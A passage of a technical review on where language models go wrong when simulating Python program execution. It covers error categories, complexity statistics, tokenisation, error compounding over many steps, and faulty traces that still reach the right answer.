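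Abdollahi and colleagues were surprised by the 143 failures at print statements, since printing a result involves no calculation. Most HumanEval+ functions return their result instead of printing it, so the label presumably covers the final output step in general. In three of the four columns, the number of print failures is equal or close to the number of misreported outputs (16 and 14, 49 and 49, 36 and 36), so the two counts probably cover mostly the same traces. But LiveCodeBench edge inputs have 42 print failures and only 17 misreported outputs, so at least 25 of those traces went wrong at the output step for some other reason.

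The count of control flow errors understates how often models went wrong at loops and branches. The annotators labeled only 89 failures as control flow errors, but 510 failures began at a loop or `if` statement. Even if all 89 began at such a line, more than 400 other failures also began there and received a different label, as the empty-range error did. The count of 89 includes only cases in which the annotators judged that the model had evaluated a condition wrongly.

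### Failures and code complexity

Abdollahi and colleagues used several measures of code complexity and found that, by some of them, models failed less often on more complex programs.

To calculate a program's *cyclomatic complexity*, its number of independent paths, one draws the program as a graph in which the nodes are blocks of code and the edges are the possible moves between them. For a single function with N nodes and E edges, the complexity is

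CC = E − N + 2

In practice this is one more than the number of decision points. `largest_rise` has two, the `for` line and the `if` line, so its complexity is 3.

The tasks the models failed were less complex on average than the tasks they solved (2.78 against 4.10). The failed tasks also scored better on a standard index of how easy code is to maintain (73.0 against 68.2). Average program length did not differ significantly (11.7 against 10.6 lines).

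The researchers used the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than values in another. Its statistic, U, counts the pairs of tasks, one from each group, in which the task from the first group has the higher value. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ. It was about 2 in a billion for cyclomatic complexity and 0.40 for program length.

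However, the study does not explain how it classified a program that a model got right for some inputs and wrong for others. It also does not give the sizes of the two groups, but readers can estimate them from the four reported values of U and their p-values. If groups of m and n tasks do not differ, U has an average of mn/2 and a standard deviation of √(mn(m + n + 1)/12). The reported values fit groups of about 80 and 520 tasks.

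That makes about 600 tasks, although the study has only 427 programs. Neither group matches the number of programs with failures, since 520 is more than the whole collection and 80 is too few, given that DeepSeek alone failed on at least one edge input for 190 programs. The average complexity of the failed tasks is also oddly low. It is below even the HumanEval+ average of 3.1, although about 65% of the failures on valid inputs come from LiveCodeBench, where the average is 5. Some programs may have entered the test more than once, or the researchers may have used only part of the data. Until the group sizes are explained, the very small p-value is weak evidence.

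Studies disagree about how strongly errors are related to cyclomatic complexity. In *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension*, Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila (2026) tested two older code models on 300 Python functions. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2, the average cyclomatic complexity was 7.42 for wrong answers and 3.84 for right ones, and the gap for CodeLlama was similar. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mächtle, Serr and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a given output was correct for a program and input. They then tried to predict when the models would be right from about 300 features of the code and the input and output texts, including cyclomatic complexity. Their best classifiers reached an average score of 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Chen and colleagues found no consistent tendency for errors to increase with cyclomatic complexity.

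If the result of Abdollahi and colleagues is real, one possible explanation is that cyclomatic complexity describes the source code, while the difficulty of simulating a program depends on what happens when it runs. `largest_rise` has a complexity of 3 whether it makes four passes through its loop or 999. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, instead counted the decisions a program makes during execution. By their method, four passes through the loop involve 8 decisions and 999 passes involve 1,998. They found that models were generally less accurate when an execution involved more decisions.

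Another explanation is that the most common errors have little to do with branches. Converting a long number to binary or computing an MD5 hash takes one line of code and adds nothing to the complexity, but a model can easily get it wrong. A program can be easy to understand and still be hard to execute by hand. *CodeReasoner* (2025) describes a check of 50 failures by small models. In 47 of them, the error arose while the model was simulating the execution, rather than while it was working out what the code did.

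Written reasoning may also help explain the two studies' opposite results. Esfahani and colleagues told their models to give only the final value, so the models had to handle every branch without writing anything down. The models in the other study could work through the branches in writing, one at a time, which may have removed much of the difficulty of complex code. But the studies also used different models and programs, so they cannot show whether written reasoning caused the difference.

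### Errors in the counts

Abdollahi and colleagues write in their summary of the categories that computation errors are the most common, "followed by Control Flow Errors and Indexing Errors". Their table supports this for computation and indexing, but control flow is seventh of the nine categories.

The totals do not quite agree either. The models failed on 1,424 valid inputs, but the errors add up to 1,400 in the table of categories, 1,399 in the chart of locations and 1,386 in a chart of categories by model. The text and the last chart both give 427 errors for Claude and 415 for DeepSeek, while the table gives 437 and 418. DeepSeek accounts for 17 of the 24 failures missing from the table. In two places the table lists more errors than there were failures. For example, it lists 50 for Claude on regular HumanEval+ inputs, where Claude failed 48 times.

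These differences are small, and the order of the nine categories is the same in the table and the chart. Disagreement about the labels could matter more, since many errors fit more than one category. If annotators moved 20 traces from indexing to control flow, control flow would overtake indexing, 109 to 107. Indexing would become the largest category only if they moved 272 traces to it from computation. The study therefore gives good evidence that computation errors were the most common in its failed traces, but little evidence for the order of second to seventh place.

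A measure of agreement would help readers judge how often annotators might disagree. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of cases on which two annotators agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Esfahani and colleagues, for instance, had a second person mark a fifth of the models' written explanations as right or wrong, and reported a kappa of 0.86. Agreement would probably be harder to reach in the study by Abdollahi and colleagues, which has no such figure, because its annotators had to find the first mistake in a long trace and give a reason for it.

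One model's name is also inconsistent. The description of the experiment and the conclusion list OpenAI's o4-mini, but most of the results are labelled GPT-4o, and one table has "GPT-4o mini". GPT-4o is a different model that was not trained as a reasoning model, and the researchers say they deliberately left out such models. The label is probably a mistake, so this report treats the results as o4-mini's.

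### The traces with right answers

The biggest limitation is that nobody labelled the traces behind right answers, which make up 15,656 (92%) of the traces for valid inputs. All of these traces could be correct, or many could contain mistakes that did not affect the output.

This also affects the comparison between categories, because a category's count depends on both how often models make the error and how often the error changes the output. A misreported final output is always counted, since it makes the answer wrong, while a wrong comparison is counted only if it leads to a wrong answer. If 100 traces misreported the output and 200 contained a wrong comparison, but half of the wrong comparisons didn't change the result, the table would show 100 errors in each category even though wrong comparisons were twice as common.

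The 48% is thus the share of computation errors among failed traces. Their share of all the models' mistakes could be higher or lower, depending on whether wrong numbers disappear before the end of the program more or less often than other errors do.

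## Do other studies find the same errors, and what causes them?

Abdollahi and colleagues drew their nine categories from one set of experiments. Researchers studying other models and tasks report many of the same errors, but in very different proportions.

### Predicting which lines run

*The Path Not Taken* (Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues, 2026) introduces DexBench, a benchmark that pairs two tasks. A model must predict which lines of a program run for a given input, and it must change that input so that the program enters a branch it did not reach before.

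With the input [9, 8, 4], for example, `largest_rise` finds no rise, so every line of the function runs except `best = d`. Changing the input to [9, 8, 10] solves the other half of the pair, because the last difference is now 2 and `best = d` runs.

DexBench has 445 such pairs, of which 298 use programs from CRUXEval, 100 from HumanEval and 47 from PythonSaga, a collection with more nesting and recursion. Hasanov and colleagues accepted a line prediction only if it matched the recorded set of lines exactly. They checked the changed inputs by running the program to see whether it reached the branch.

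Claude Sonnet 4 did best on the two tasks combined. On its first attempt, it predicted the right lines for 91.9% of CRUXEval programs and found a working input for 94.3%. On PythonSaga, those figures were 59.6% and 91.5%. GPT-5 Mini predicted the right lines for only 36.2% of PythonSaga programs but found a working input for 83.0%. The scoring probably accounts for part of the gap between the tasks, since many inputs can reach a given branch but only one set of lines is correct.

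Hasanov and colleagues then read failed traces from four models and labelled the errors. They used most of Abdollahi and colleagues' categories, but had no label for indexing errors. They added null responses (empty or incomplete answers) and output-format errors (answers in the wrong form, such as a list where the function takes separate values). In the table, the number before each slash is for predicting lines and the number after it is for changing the input.

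| Label | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 Mini | Grok-4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null response | 90 / 81 | 40 / 33 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 6 | 132 / 120 |
| Hallucination | 51 / 0 | 41 / 0 | 79 / 0 | 46 / 0 | 217 / 0 |
| Prompt misread | 57 / 18 | 4 / 0 | 7 / 5 | 4 / 3 | 72 / 26 |
| Output format | 0 / 22 | 0 / 39 | 0 / 11 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 73 |
| Skipped statements | 17 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 19 / 0 | 37 / 0 |
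| Failure to verify | 0 / 1 | 1 / 3 | 1 / 3 | 5 / 3 | 7 / 10 |
| Computation | 3 / 2 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 7 / 6 |
| Control flow | 3 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 2 | 1 / 4 | 4 / 8 |
| Misjudged built-in function | 1 / 2 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 4 | 2 / 8 |
| Misreported final output | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 5 / 0 |
| Total | 223 / 127 | 89 / 77 | 88 / 24 | 83 / 23 | 483 / 251 |

Most of these 734 labels have little to do with simulating a program. Null responses and format errors account for 325. Another 98 are for misunderstanding the task, for instance by targeting the line with the condition instead of the branch below it. In the 217 "hallucinations," the model listed a line that Python does not count as executable, such as one containing only `else:`.

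This convention accounts for 79 of Grok-4's 88 labels on line prediction. In a separate test, Hasanov and colleagues gave Grok-4 and GPT-5 Mini a list of feasible answers to choose from. Removing the list lowered Grok-4's performance far more than GPT-5 Mini's. The researchers attribute this to Grok-4's sensitivity to complex prompts, but a simpler explanation is that the list contained no non-executable lines.

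Computation errors make up only 2% of the labels, compared with 48% in the study by Abdollahi and colleagues. The figures are compatible because a model predicting which lines run needs a variable's value only when that value decides a branch, and the model never has to state the program's output.

DexBench does little to confirm that the nine categories are the right ones, because its annotators started from them. The studies also share two of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

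The labels do not correspond one-to-one with failed traces either. Claude's scores imply about 60 failed line predictions, but the table has 83 labels for them. For the changed inputs, it has 23 labels for about 37 failures, so some failures apparently have no label.

One published trace has two labels, computation error and prompt misunderstanding. Claude needed a letter that appears in `abbkebaniuuwrzvr` an even number of times, and at least once. It counted four "b"s and chose that letter, but the string has three. It also counted two "e"s where there is one. Its counts for "a", "u" and "r" were correct, and any of those letters would have worked.

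### How the classifications compare

Other studies describe failures in their own ways. *Debugging code world models* examines one model, trained on recordings of Python executions, and groups its wrong answers by the type of value involved. *Can Large Language Models Understand Intermediate Representations?* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and four other older models on programs in intermediate code, a low-level form that compilers produce when translating source code into machine code. La Malfa and colleagues also tested models that are now several generations old.

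| Abdollahi and colleagues | Hasanov and colleagues | *Debugging code world models* | Jiang and colleagues; La Malfa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Same | Wrong counts and ranges | Wrong results of logical instructions (La Malfa) |
| Indexing | No label | Wrong string slices | – |
| Control flow | Same | – | Misread loops and branches (Jiang) |
| Skipped statements | Executed lines missing from the list | – | Omitted instructions (Jiang) |
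| Misreported final output | Same | – | – |
| Misread input | Misunderstood task | – | – |
| Misjudged built-in or library function | Same | Wrong results for string methods | – |
| Hallucination | Non-executable lines listed as executed | Wrong program line written as the next one | – |
| Failure to verify | Changed input not properly linked to the target branch | – | Guesses based on function names (Jiang) |
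| No counterpart | Null response; output format | Trace cut off at the token limit | Familiar algorithm recalled (La Malfa) |

Skipped steps, wrong branches and misjudged library functions appear in studies that did not start from the nine categories. This is better evidence for these errors than their reappearance in DexBench. But "hallucination" has a different meaning in each of the three columns where it applies. In the code world model, it means writing down a program line that is not the next one. Because the program is in the model's prompt, this is closer to misreading than to invention.

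Some errors do not fit well anywhere in the table. In one case from La Malfa and colleagues, GPT-4 was asked for the final value of `a4`. The last line to change it was `a4 = a3`, when `a3` was 20. Python copies the value at that moment, so `a4` stays at 20. GPT-4 followed `a3` through two later changes and answered 22, as if the assignment kept the two variables equal.

### Long traces and string values

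The code world model writes out each line of the program as it executes, along with the variables that changed. *Debugging code world models* tested it on 800 CRUXEval cases and 723 HumanEval cases, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per trace. A token is a chunk of text, often a few characters long, that a model reads or writes as a unit.

Traces that hit the limit make up 4.1% of HumanEval cases, nearly half of the failures there, but only 0.8% of CRUXEval cases. Even a short function can produce a long trace, for example when it goes through a string letter by letter.

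The paper attributes these failures to the cost of recording the state at every step, not to wrong execution. One of its examples suggests otherwise. The program contains these lines:

```
for n in numbers[index:]:
    numbers.insert(index, n)
```

This loop ends, because `numbers[index:]` copies part of the list before the loop starts, and the copy does not grow. The paper calls it an infinite loop because the list keeps growing, but its own catalogue of failures gives the correct output as [-2, 4, -4]. If the model's trace went on until it hit the limit, the model had probably made the same mistake about the copy, and that mistake caused the cut-off.

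Strings are the other main source of failures. On CRUXEval, they account for 46% of the correct outputs but 73% of the cases that the model got wrong without hitting the limit. On HumanEval, the figures are 17% and 44%, although the second is based on only 32 wrong answers.

To see whether the strings themselves were the problem, the paper tested programs that apply several small functions one after another. The model was right on all 70 programs that applied five functions to non-string values, such as numbers, lists and sets. For strings, the paper tested 100 random combinations of each length, built from 15 functions that the model usually simulated correctly on their own (95.3% accuracy on average). The last column below shows the expected accuracy if errors were independent and no more common when functions were combined.

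| String functions in a row | Measured accuracy | Expected from 95.3% per function |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 91% |
| 3 | 58% | 87% |
| 4 | 39% | 82% |
| 5 | 25% | 79% |

The model did much worse than its accuracy on single functions would predict, so combining the functions must make each step harder. The paper attributes this to how the model represents strings. However, some string functions repeat the text or insert separators, so the strings also get longer and stranger with each step. The non-string functions are much easier, and several return their input unchanged or nearly unchanged. The experiment shows that combined string functions are hard for this model, but it does not separate the effect of how the model represents strings from the effects of string length and function difficulty.

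### Evidence for a cause

The best evidence for a cause comes from an intervention, in which researchers change the suspected cause, keep everything else as similar as possible and see whether the errors change. Researchers have done this for miscopied program lines, familiar algorithms and earlier mistakes in the model's context. The only intervention on tokenisation covered here changed several things at once. The idea that models guess the behaviour of library functions from common usage is still only an inference from their mistakes.

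### Tokenisation that hides characters

Before a model reads a text, software called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens and gives each one a number. The same characters can end up in different tokens depending on what is next to them.

*Debugging code world models* illustrates this with Python's `rsplit`, which cuts a text wherever it finds a given separator. The separator `-.` is a single token on its own, but the text `a-.-.b` is split into the tokens `a`, `-`, `.-`, `.` and `b`, which do not include it. The correct result is `['a', '', 'b']`, but the model answered `['a', '-', 'b']`.

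This explanation is plausible, and it would also fit Claude's miscounted "b"s and similar errors in the study by Abdollahi and colleagues. But matching the pattern of tokens to a wrong answer after the fact does not show that the tokens caused the error.

The paper also tested the model on new versions of the programs it had got wrong, rewritten to do the same thing in smaller steps. For example, a call that finds a letter in a string became a loop that compares one character at a time. The model got about 43 of the 120 failed CRUXEval cases right after the change, which raised its accuracy there from 85.0% to 90.4%. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 92% on HumanEval and by 3 to 5 percentage points on the combined string functions.

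Some of the improvement may be unrelated to tokens, because the rewriting also split up nested expressions, which made the model write down more intermediate values. The paper rewrote only programs the model had got wrong, so accuracy could not fall, and it reports no second attempt at the original versions for comparison. A cleaner test would change only the characters in the strings, so that the separator is its own token in one version but not in the other.

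### Small errors over many steps

A model that is right 99.9% of the time at each step can still fail on most long programs. If p is the probability of getting one step right, the probability of getting t steps right in a row is

pᵗ

For p = 0.999 and t = 1,000, this is about 0.37. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps H that a model can complete with a success rate s:

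H ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

A model has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error when p = 0.99, and 693 steps when p = 0.999. A small improvement in accuracy per step therefore lets a model simulate much longer programs.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that every step is equally hard and that the model never corrects itself. But reasoning models sometimes notice and fix their errors, and the steps in a real program differ greatly in difficulty. For example, setting a variable to 0 is much easier than computing an MD5 hash.

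Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant, using a task much simpler than most programs. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words with a number for each. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

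The models also got worse from turn to turn. Sinha and colleagues scored each addition relative to the model's previous total, so a wrong total did not make every later answer count as wrong. To find out why accuracy fell, they replaced the models' earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of wrong totals. Even with an error-free history, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text affects accuracy. The models also did worse when the history contained more wrong totals. The researchers call this effect *self-conditioning*, and it also occurred in larger models.

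These models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The reasoning models in the study were not affected by the wrong totals, and they could complete far more steps in a single response, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and more than 2,100 for GPT-5. However, the wrong totals were in the answers to earlier turns, so the experiment does not show whether a reasoning model that makes a mistake partway through a simulated trace is more likely to make another later in the same trace.

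*Debugging code world models* looked more closely at what goes wrong in a long trace. Its programs have five variables and up to 128 lines such as `a, b, c, d, e = c, e, b, a, d`, each of which rearranges the values. The code world model has to write down the next line of the program and then the new values. Its accuracy collapsed on programs with more than 64 of these lines. (GPT-5 also did worse on longer programs, but the prompt told it to give only the final values.)

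In most failures, the code world model wrote down the wrong line of the program, then often applied that line correctly. When given the correct line at each step, the model got 90% of the 128-line programs right, which means it applied about 99.92% of the lines correctly if errors are independent. This is good evidence that, for this model and this kind of program, the main problem was copying the program rather than updating the values. Many reasoning models do not copy out every line, so they may fail in other ways.

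### A familiar algorithm in place of the one on the page

A model may match code to a well-known program and give that program's usual answer, even if the code is slightly different. La Malfa and colleagues tested this in 2024 with five standard algorithms, each paired with a variant of similar length and complexity that gives different results. For example, they paired a sum of numbers with a version that adds the even numbers and subtracts the odd ones. They also removed the functions' names. GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and LLaMA3-70B were accurate on the standard versions and much less accurate on the variants.

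Because the two programs in each pair are so similar, the results are fairly direct evidence that familiarity matters. They do not show how often current reasoning models make the same mistake, though, because the models tested are from 2023 and 2024.

GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 had their worst result on an altered bubble sort. A bubble sort goes through a list repeatedly, compares neighbouring elements and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Both models scored zero on a version with these two lines in place of the swap, where `xs` is the list:

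```
xs[j] = max(xs[j], xs[j+1])
xs[j+1] = min(xs[j], xs[j+1])
```

La Malfa and colleagues present this as a more convoluted way to sort a list in descending order, but as printed the program does not sort. The first line overwrites `xs[j]` before the second line reads it, so a smaller number on the left is lost and the second line never changes anything. For the list [3, 10, 4, 9, 8], it returns [10, 10, 9, 9, 8] instead of [10, 9, 8, 4, 3].

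A model that recognised a bubble sort and wrote down the sorted list would therefore have been wrong for nearly every input, which could explain the score of zero. The models may instead have tried to follow the code and failed. The paper does not print their answers, so readers cannot tell which happened.

Another case from La Malfa and colleagues shows more clearly that a model was not following the code. In a list of 30 numbers, 58 appeared four times, but the model's sorted list contained only three 58s. An ordinary bubble sort only swaps elements, so it cannot lose one. La Malfa and colleagues suspect that the model left out a 58 because so many repetitions in a row are improbable in ordinary text, but they did not test this.

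Jiang and colleagues saw similar shortcuts with intermediate code. They asked models which statements about the outputs of 164 programs were true. GPT-4 got every statement right for 118 programs when it saw the C++ source code, but for only 59 when it saw the same programs as intermediate code. Models typically described the execution in five to seven broad steps instead of following the program's instructions. For example, one program deletes strings of odd length from a list and sorts the rest, but the model skipped the deletion. In 35 of the 164 cases, GPT-4 guessed from function names or from patterns in the expected results.

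The two versions of each program do the same thing, so GPT-4's lower score must come from the form of the code. This does not show that recall was the reason, because intermediate code is also longer and its structure is harder to read. The guesses in the reasoning logs are better evidence of recall. Jiang and colleagues also say that the models guess because they are less confident, but they did not measure confidence separately.

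### Guessing what a library function does

DexBench describes a mistake much like the one Claude made with `split()` in the study by Abdollahi and colleagues. It involves a program that cuts a text into lines with `splitlines()` and stops when it reaches an empty line. Claude had to find an input that makes the program stop.

Claude chose `'A\n'`, the letter A followed by a line break, and expected `splitlines()` to return "A" and an empty line. It returns only "A", because it does not count an empty piece after the last line break. The more common `split('\n')` would have returned both. Claude's trace also listed an input with two line breaks, which would have worked.

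Hasanov and colleagues conclude that Claude misunderstands `splitlines()`. Claude may have applied the rule for `split('\n')` instead, but a single trace cannot show that. It could also have learned the correct rule and made a one-off error, especially since it described the input with two line breaks correctly.

Tokenisation is a competing explanation for errors with some string functions. `rstrip` removes certain characters from the end of a text. In one CRUXEval case the result should have ended in "XQuery 2.", but the code world model left it as "XQuery 2.2". The model may have had the wrong rule for `rstrip`, or tokenisation may have made it hard to separate the last digit from the characters before it.

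Researchers could distinguish these explanations by replacing the library call with an equivalent function whose code is in the program. If the model then gets the answer right on the same text, it probably had the wrong rule for the library call. The rewritten programs in *Debugging code world models* come close to this test for a few operations, such as finding or counting a single letter. But they also make the model handle the text one character at a time, so an improvement could come from either change.

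## How can a faulty trace end in the right answer?

A simulated trace can be right or wrong, and so can the final answer, which gives four combinations.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trace matches the execution | Correct simulation | Misreported final output |
| Trace departs from the execution | Coincidental correctness | Ordinary failure |

Abdollahi and colleagues include misreported final output, a wrong answer given after a sound trace, among their nine error categories. The opposite case is *coincidental correctness*, in which a faulty trace ends in the right answer. A test that checks only the output fails the first and passes the second, although the first has the better trace.

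For example, suppose a model simulates the program `largest_rise` on [3, 10, 4, 9, 8] but reads the 9 as a 7.

| Pass | True d | d in the trace | best afterwards, in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | −6 | −6 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 7 |

Two of the four differences are wrong, and one of them has the wrong sign. But neither exceeds 7, so the model still returns the right answer. On the list [3, 5, 4, 9, 8], the same misreading gives the differences 2, −1, 3 and 1. The model then returns 3 instead of the correct 5, because this time the 9 is part of the largest rise.

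The result also depends on which digit the model substitutes for the 9. In the first list, any digit from 1 to 8 still leads to 7, and only 0 changes the answer. In the second list, 3 is the only wrong digit that leads to the right answer. The differences become 2, −1, −1 and 5, so the 5 comes from the wrong pair of numbers.

### How faults stay hidden in software

The term "coincidental correctness" comes from software testing, where the fault is in the program and the computer executes it exactly as written. A test reveals a fault only if the program reaches the fault, the fault corrupts the state, and the corruption propagates to the output. *A dynamic failure model for performing propagation and infection analysis* (Voas, 1990) presents a method for finding places in a program where faults can easily hide. The method changes values while the program runs and measures how often this changes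 the output. *PIE* (Voas, 1992) describes three probabilities to estimate for a section of a program: that it executes, that it affects the program's data, and that the affected data change the output.

*Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues, 2018) illustrates these conditions with a small program that should return the median of three numbers x, y and z. One line sets the result to y instead of x. For the input 5, 3, 4, the program never reaches that line. For 3, 3, 5, it reaches the line, but x and y are both 3, so no value goes wrong. For 2, 1, 3, it returns 1 instead of 2, and the test fails. Abou Assi and colleagues call the second case *weak* coincidental correctness. In the *strong* form, a value does go wrong but the output is still right.

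Both forms can occur when a model simulates a program. Suppose a model treats `split()` as `split(' ')`, which cuts at every space. If the words in the text have exactly one space between them and none at either end, the two calls produce the same pieces. Every line of the trace is then correct, and even a perfect comparison with the execution trace would not reveal the mistake. If the text ends in a space, the trace contains an extra empty piece, and the answer is wrong only if that piece affects the output.

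The comparison with software is limited because a computer continues correctly from the wrong value after a fault, while a model can make another mistake or give an answer that doesn't follow from its trace.

### Values the program discards

A program often throws away information on the way to its output. `largest_rise` keeps only the maximum, so most errors in the smaller differences disappear. Remainders have a similar effect, as in this Python version of an example from Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs*:

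```
def f(x):
    x = 2 + x
    if x > 0:
        x = x % 4
    else:
        x = x + 1
    return x
```

The expression `x % 4` is the remainder after division by 4. For the input 5, the first line gives 7 and the function returns 3. If a model reads `2 + x` as `3 * x`, it writes 15 instead of 7, but 15 also leaves a remainder of 3. For the input 4, the same mistake makes the model return 0 instead of 2. If the last line were `return x >= 0`, the answer would be correct again, since 0 and 2 would both give True.

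Abou Assi and colleagues describe a rough measure of this loss of information, the *domain-to-range ratio*, which is the number of possible inputs to a piece of code divided by the number of possible outputs. If x can be any whole number from 1 to 5, `x + 1` has a ratio of 5/5 = 1 and loses nothing. `x % 3` has three possible results, so its ratio is 5/3, or about 1.67. `x > 2` can only be true or false, so its ratio is 5/2 = 2.5. A high ratio means that many errors could disappear, but it does not determine whether a particular one will. In `largest_rise`, writing 3 for a difference of 5 doesn't change the result of `d > best` when `best` is 7, but it does when `best` is 4.

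Sometimes the program never uses the wrong value:

```
def first_word(text):
    words = text.split()
    n = len(words)
    return words[0]
```

A model can miscount the words by any amount here, because `n` has no effect on the output.

Longer executions give a program more chances to discard a wrong value. Abou Assi and colleagues studied 395 real bugs from six Java libraries. In test runs where a value went wrong but the output was right, the program executed more statements between the bug and the output, on average, than in runs that failed. Those statements included more conditions and more remainder operations. The pattern was strong in four libraries and weak in the other two.

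Jahangirova and colleagues used bugs from the same collection. They found almost no hidden errors when they checked the result of the single method that contained the bug, but a rate of 11.4% when they ran a whole program. These rates may be a poor guide to simulated traces. Most simulation tests use a single short function, which would suggest that hidden errors are rare there too, but a model may slip in only one pass through a loop, while a bug affects every execution of the faulty line. The rest of the program can more easily discard a single wrong value.

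### Errors that cancel

Some programs do not discard anything:

```
def total(xs):
    s = 0
    for x in xs:
        s = s + x
    return s
```

The right output for [4, 7, 9] is 20, and misreading just one of the numbers changes it. But a model that reads both the 7 and the 9 as 8 still gets 20, because the first misreading is 1 too high and the second is 1 too low.

Cancellation requires at least two errors that exactly offset each other. If a model misreads two numbers and each is equally likely to be off by −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 or 3, the errors cancel in one case out of six. A wider range of possible errors makes cancellation less likely.

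A single invalid step can also happen to give the right number. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied a small model's solutions to mathematics problems and sorted the 131 flaws behind its right answers into six categories. Numerical coincidence accounts for 22 of them. Their example simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the 6 in both numbers, which correctly gives 1/4. They classify another 15 flaws as errors that do not affect the outcome, such as finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks only for the absolute value of x.

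### When few answers are possible

If a program can return only True or False, even a guess has a good chance of being right. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, give two examples with this function:

```
def isAcronym(words, s):
    return s == "".join([w[0] for w in words])
```

The function joins the first letters of the words and compares the result with `s`. For the words "an" and "apple" and the string "a", the joined letters are "aa", so the function returns False. The models CodeGemma and Mistral both answered False. CodeGemma's explanation was that each word begins with "a" but the string also begins with "a", which is not a difference. Mistral's explanation was that "apple" does not begin with "a".

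A faulty trace that ends in True or False at random is right half the time. If the function returns False for 90% of the test inputs, a model that always answers False gets 90% right without reading the code. In one of the contests that Mang and colleagues used, the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess would be right only one time in a thousand.

Feedback can also reveal the answer. GraniteCode, another model in the study, first answered True for the same input. After Orvalho and Kwiatkowska told it this was incorrect, it answered False, the only other possibility. Its new explanation gave the first letters as "an" instead of "aa", but Orvalho and Kwiatkowska present this as a correct prediction based on sound reasoning. This shows that experts can overlook a wrong value when the answer is right.

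### Answers from memory or from the program's purpose

A model may already know the answer, or may be able to infer it from what the function is evidently for:

```
def sum_to(n):
    s = 0
    for i in range(1, n + 1):
        s = s + i
    return s
```

For n = 100, the function returns 5050. After adding 37, the running total should be 703. If a model writes 693 instead and makes no other mistake, it should end with 5040. If it answers 5050 anyway, the answer did not come from the written additions. The model could have remembered 5050, which appears in many mathematics books, or recognised that the function adds the numbers from 1 to n and used the formula n(n + 1)/2.

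Mang and colleagues found some evidence that models recall answers to math problems. They use the term *miracle step* for the point where a solution that has gone wrong or become incoherent suddenly states the correct result. To see whether the model could reach the answers without written reasoning, they had it produce only final answers and collected the 64 most likely ones for each problem. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps and 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws.

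The difference suggests that the model could reach the answers more easily when it made a miracle step. Mang and colleagues consider memorisation a likely contributor, because the problems were difficult and most had far too many possible answers to guess blindly. But having the right answer among 64 candidates is a much weaker condition than remembering it. Their classification also contains only 21 miracle steps, so a few problems could change the 83% considerably.

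Models may also recall answers in tests of program simulation. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska warn that three of the models they tested, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, may have seen LiveCodeBench during training. They also replaced names in the programs with random letters, which does not change what the programs do. Gemini 3's accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell from 100% to 68.1%. The model may have relied on meaningful names to infer what the programs were for, or recognised programs it had seen before. But accuracy rose for the other eight models, including from 48.0% to 62.4% for SemCoder. The researchers made up to two altered versions of each program, and the extra attempts may account for part of the increase. The experiment shows that names can affect the answers, but not that models generally infer the answers from them.

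### Corrections that do not appear in the text

A model can also recover from an error without correcting it in the trace. Suppose it simulates `largest_rise` on [3, 5, 4, 9, 8], writes "7 − 4 = 3" in the third pass, and then gives the correct answer, 5. The original list is still in the prompt, so the model can use the 9 when it produces the answer even though its trace contains a 7.

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, tested whether models recover from errors. They changed a number in a correct solution to a mathematics word problem, gave the model the text up to that point and let it continue. They checked by hand that each error would lead to a wrong answer if carried through. The models often reached the right answer anyway, sometimes by pointing out the error and correcting it, and sometimes by continuing with the right value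 without mentioning the error.

GPT-4 recovered most often when the changed number had already appeared correctly earlier in the text. This case is most like a misread input, because the model can look up the right value in both. It recovered less often from a wrong result in a new calculation, and least often when the wrong result appeared twice. The position of the error strongly affected how often GPT-4 acknowledged and corrected it, but had less effect on how often it recovered silently.

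These models were older and the researchers had inserted the errors, so the results don't show how often current models silently correct their own mistakes. They do show that a right answer after a wrong value is not always luck, because the models had to use the right value somewhere to recover.

It can be hard to tell from a trace which of these mechanisms produced the right answer. In another example from Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, a program counts the whole numbers covered by the ranges 1 to 3 and 5 to 8, and the right answer is 7. Llama 3.2 first answered 8, then changed its answer to 7 after being told that 8 was wrong. Its second explanation lists only six numbers (1, 2, 5, 6, 7 and 8). The model may have counted 3 without listing it, or it may have miscounted the six numbers as seven, so that two errors cancelled. It may also have tried the next lower number.

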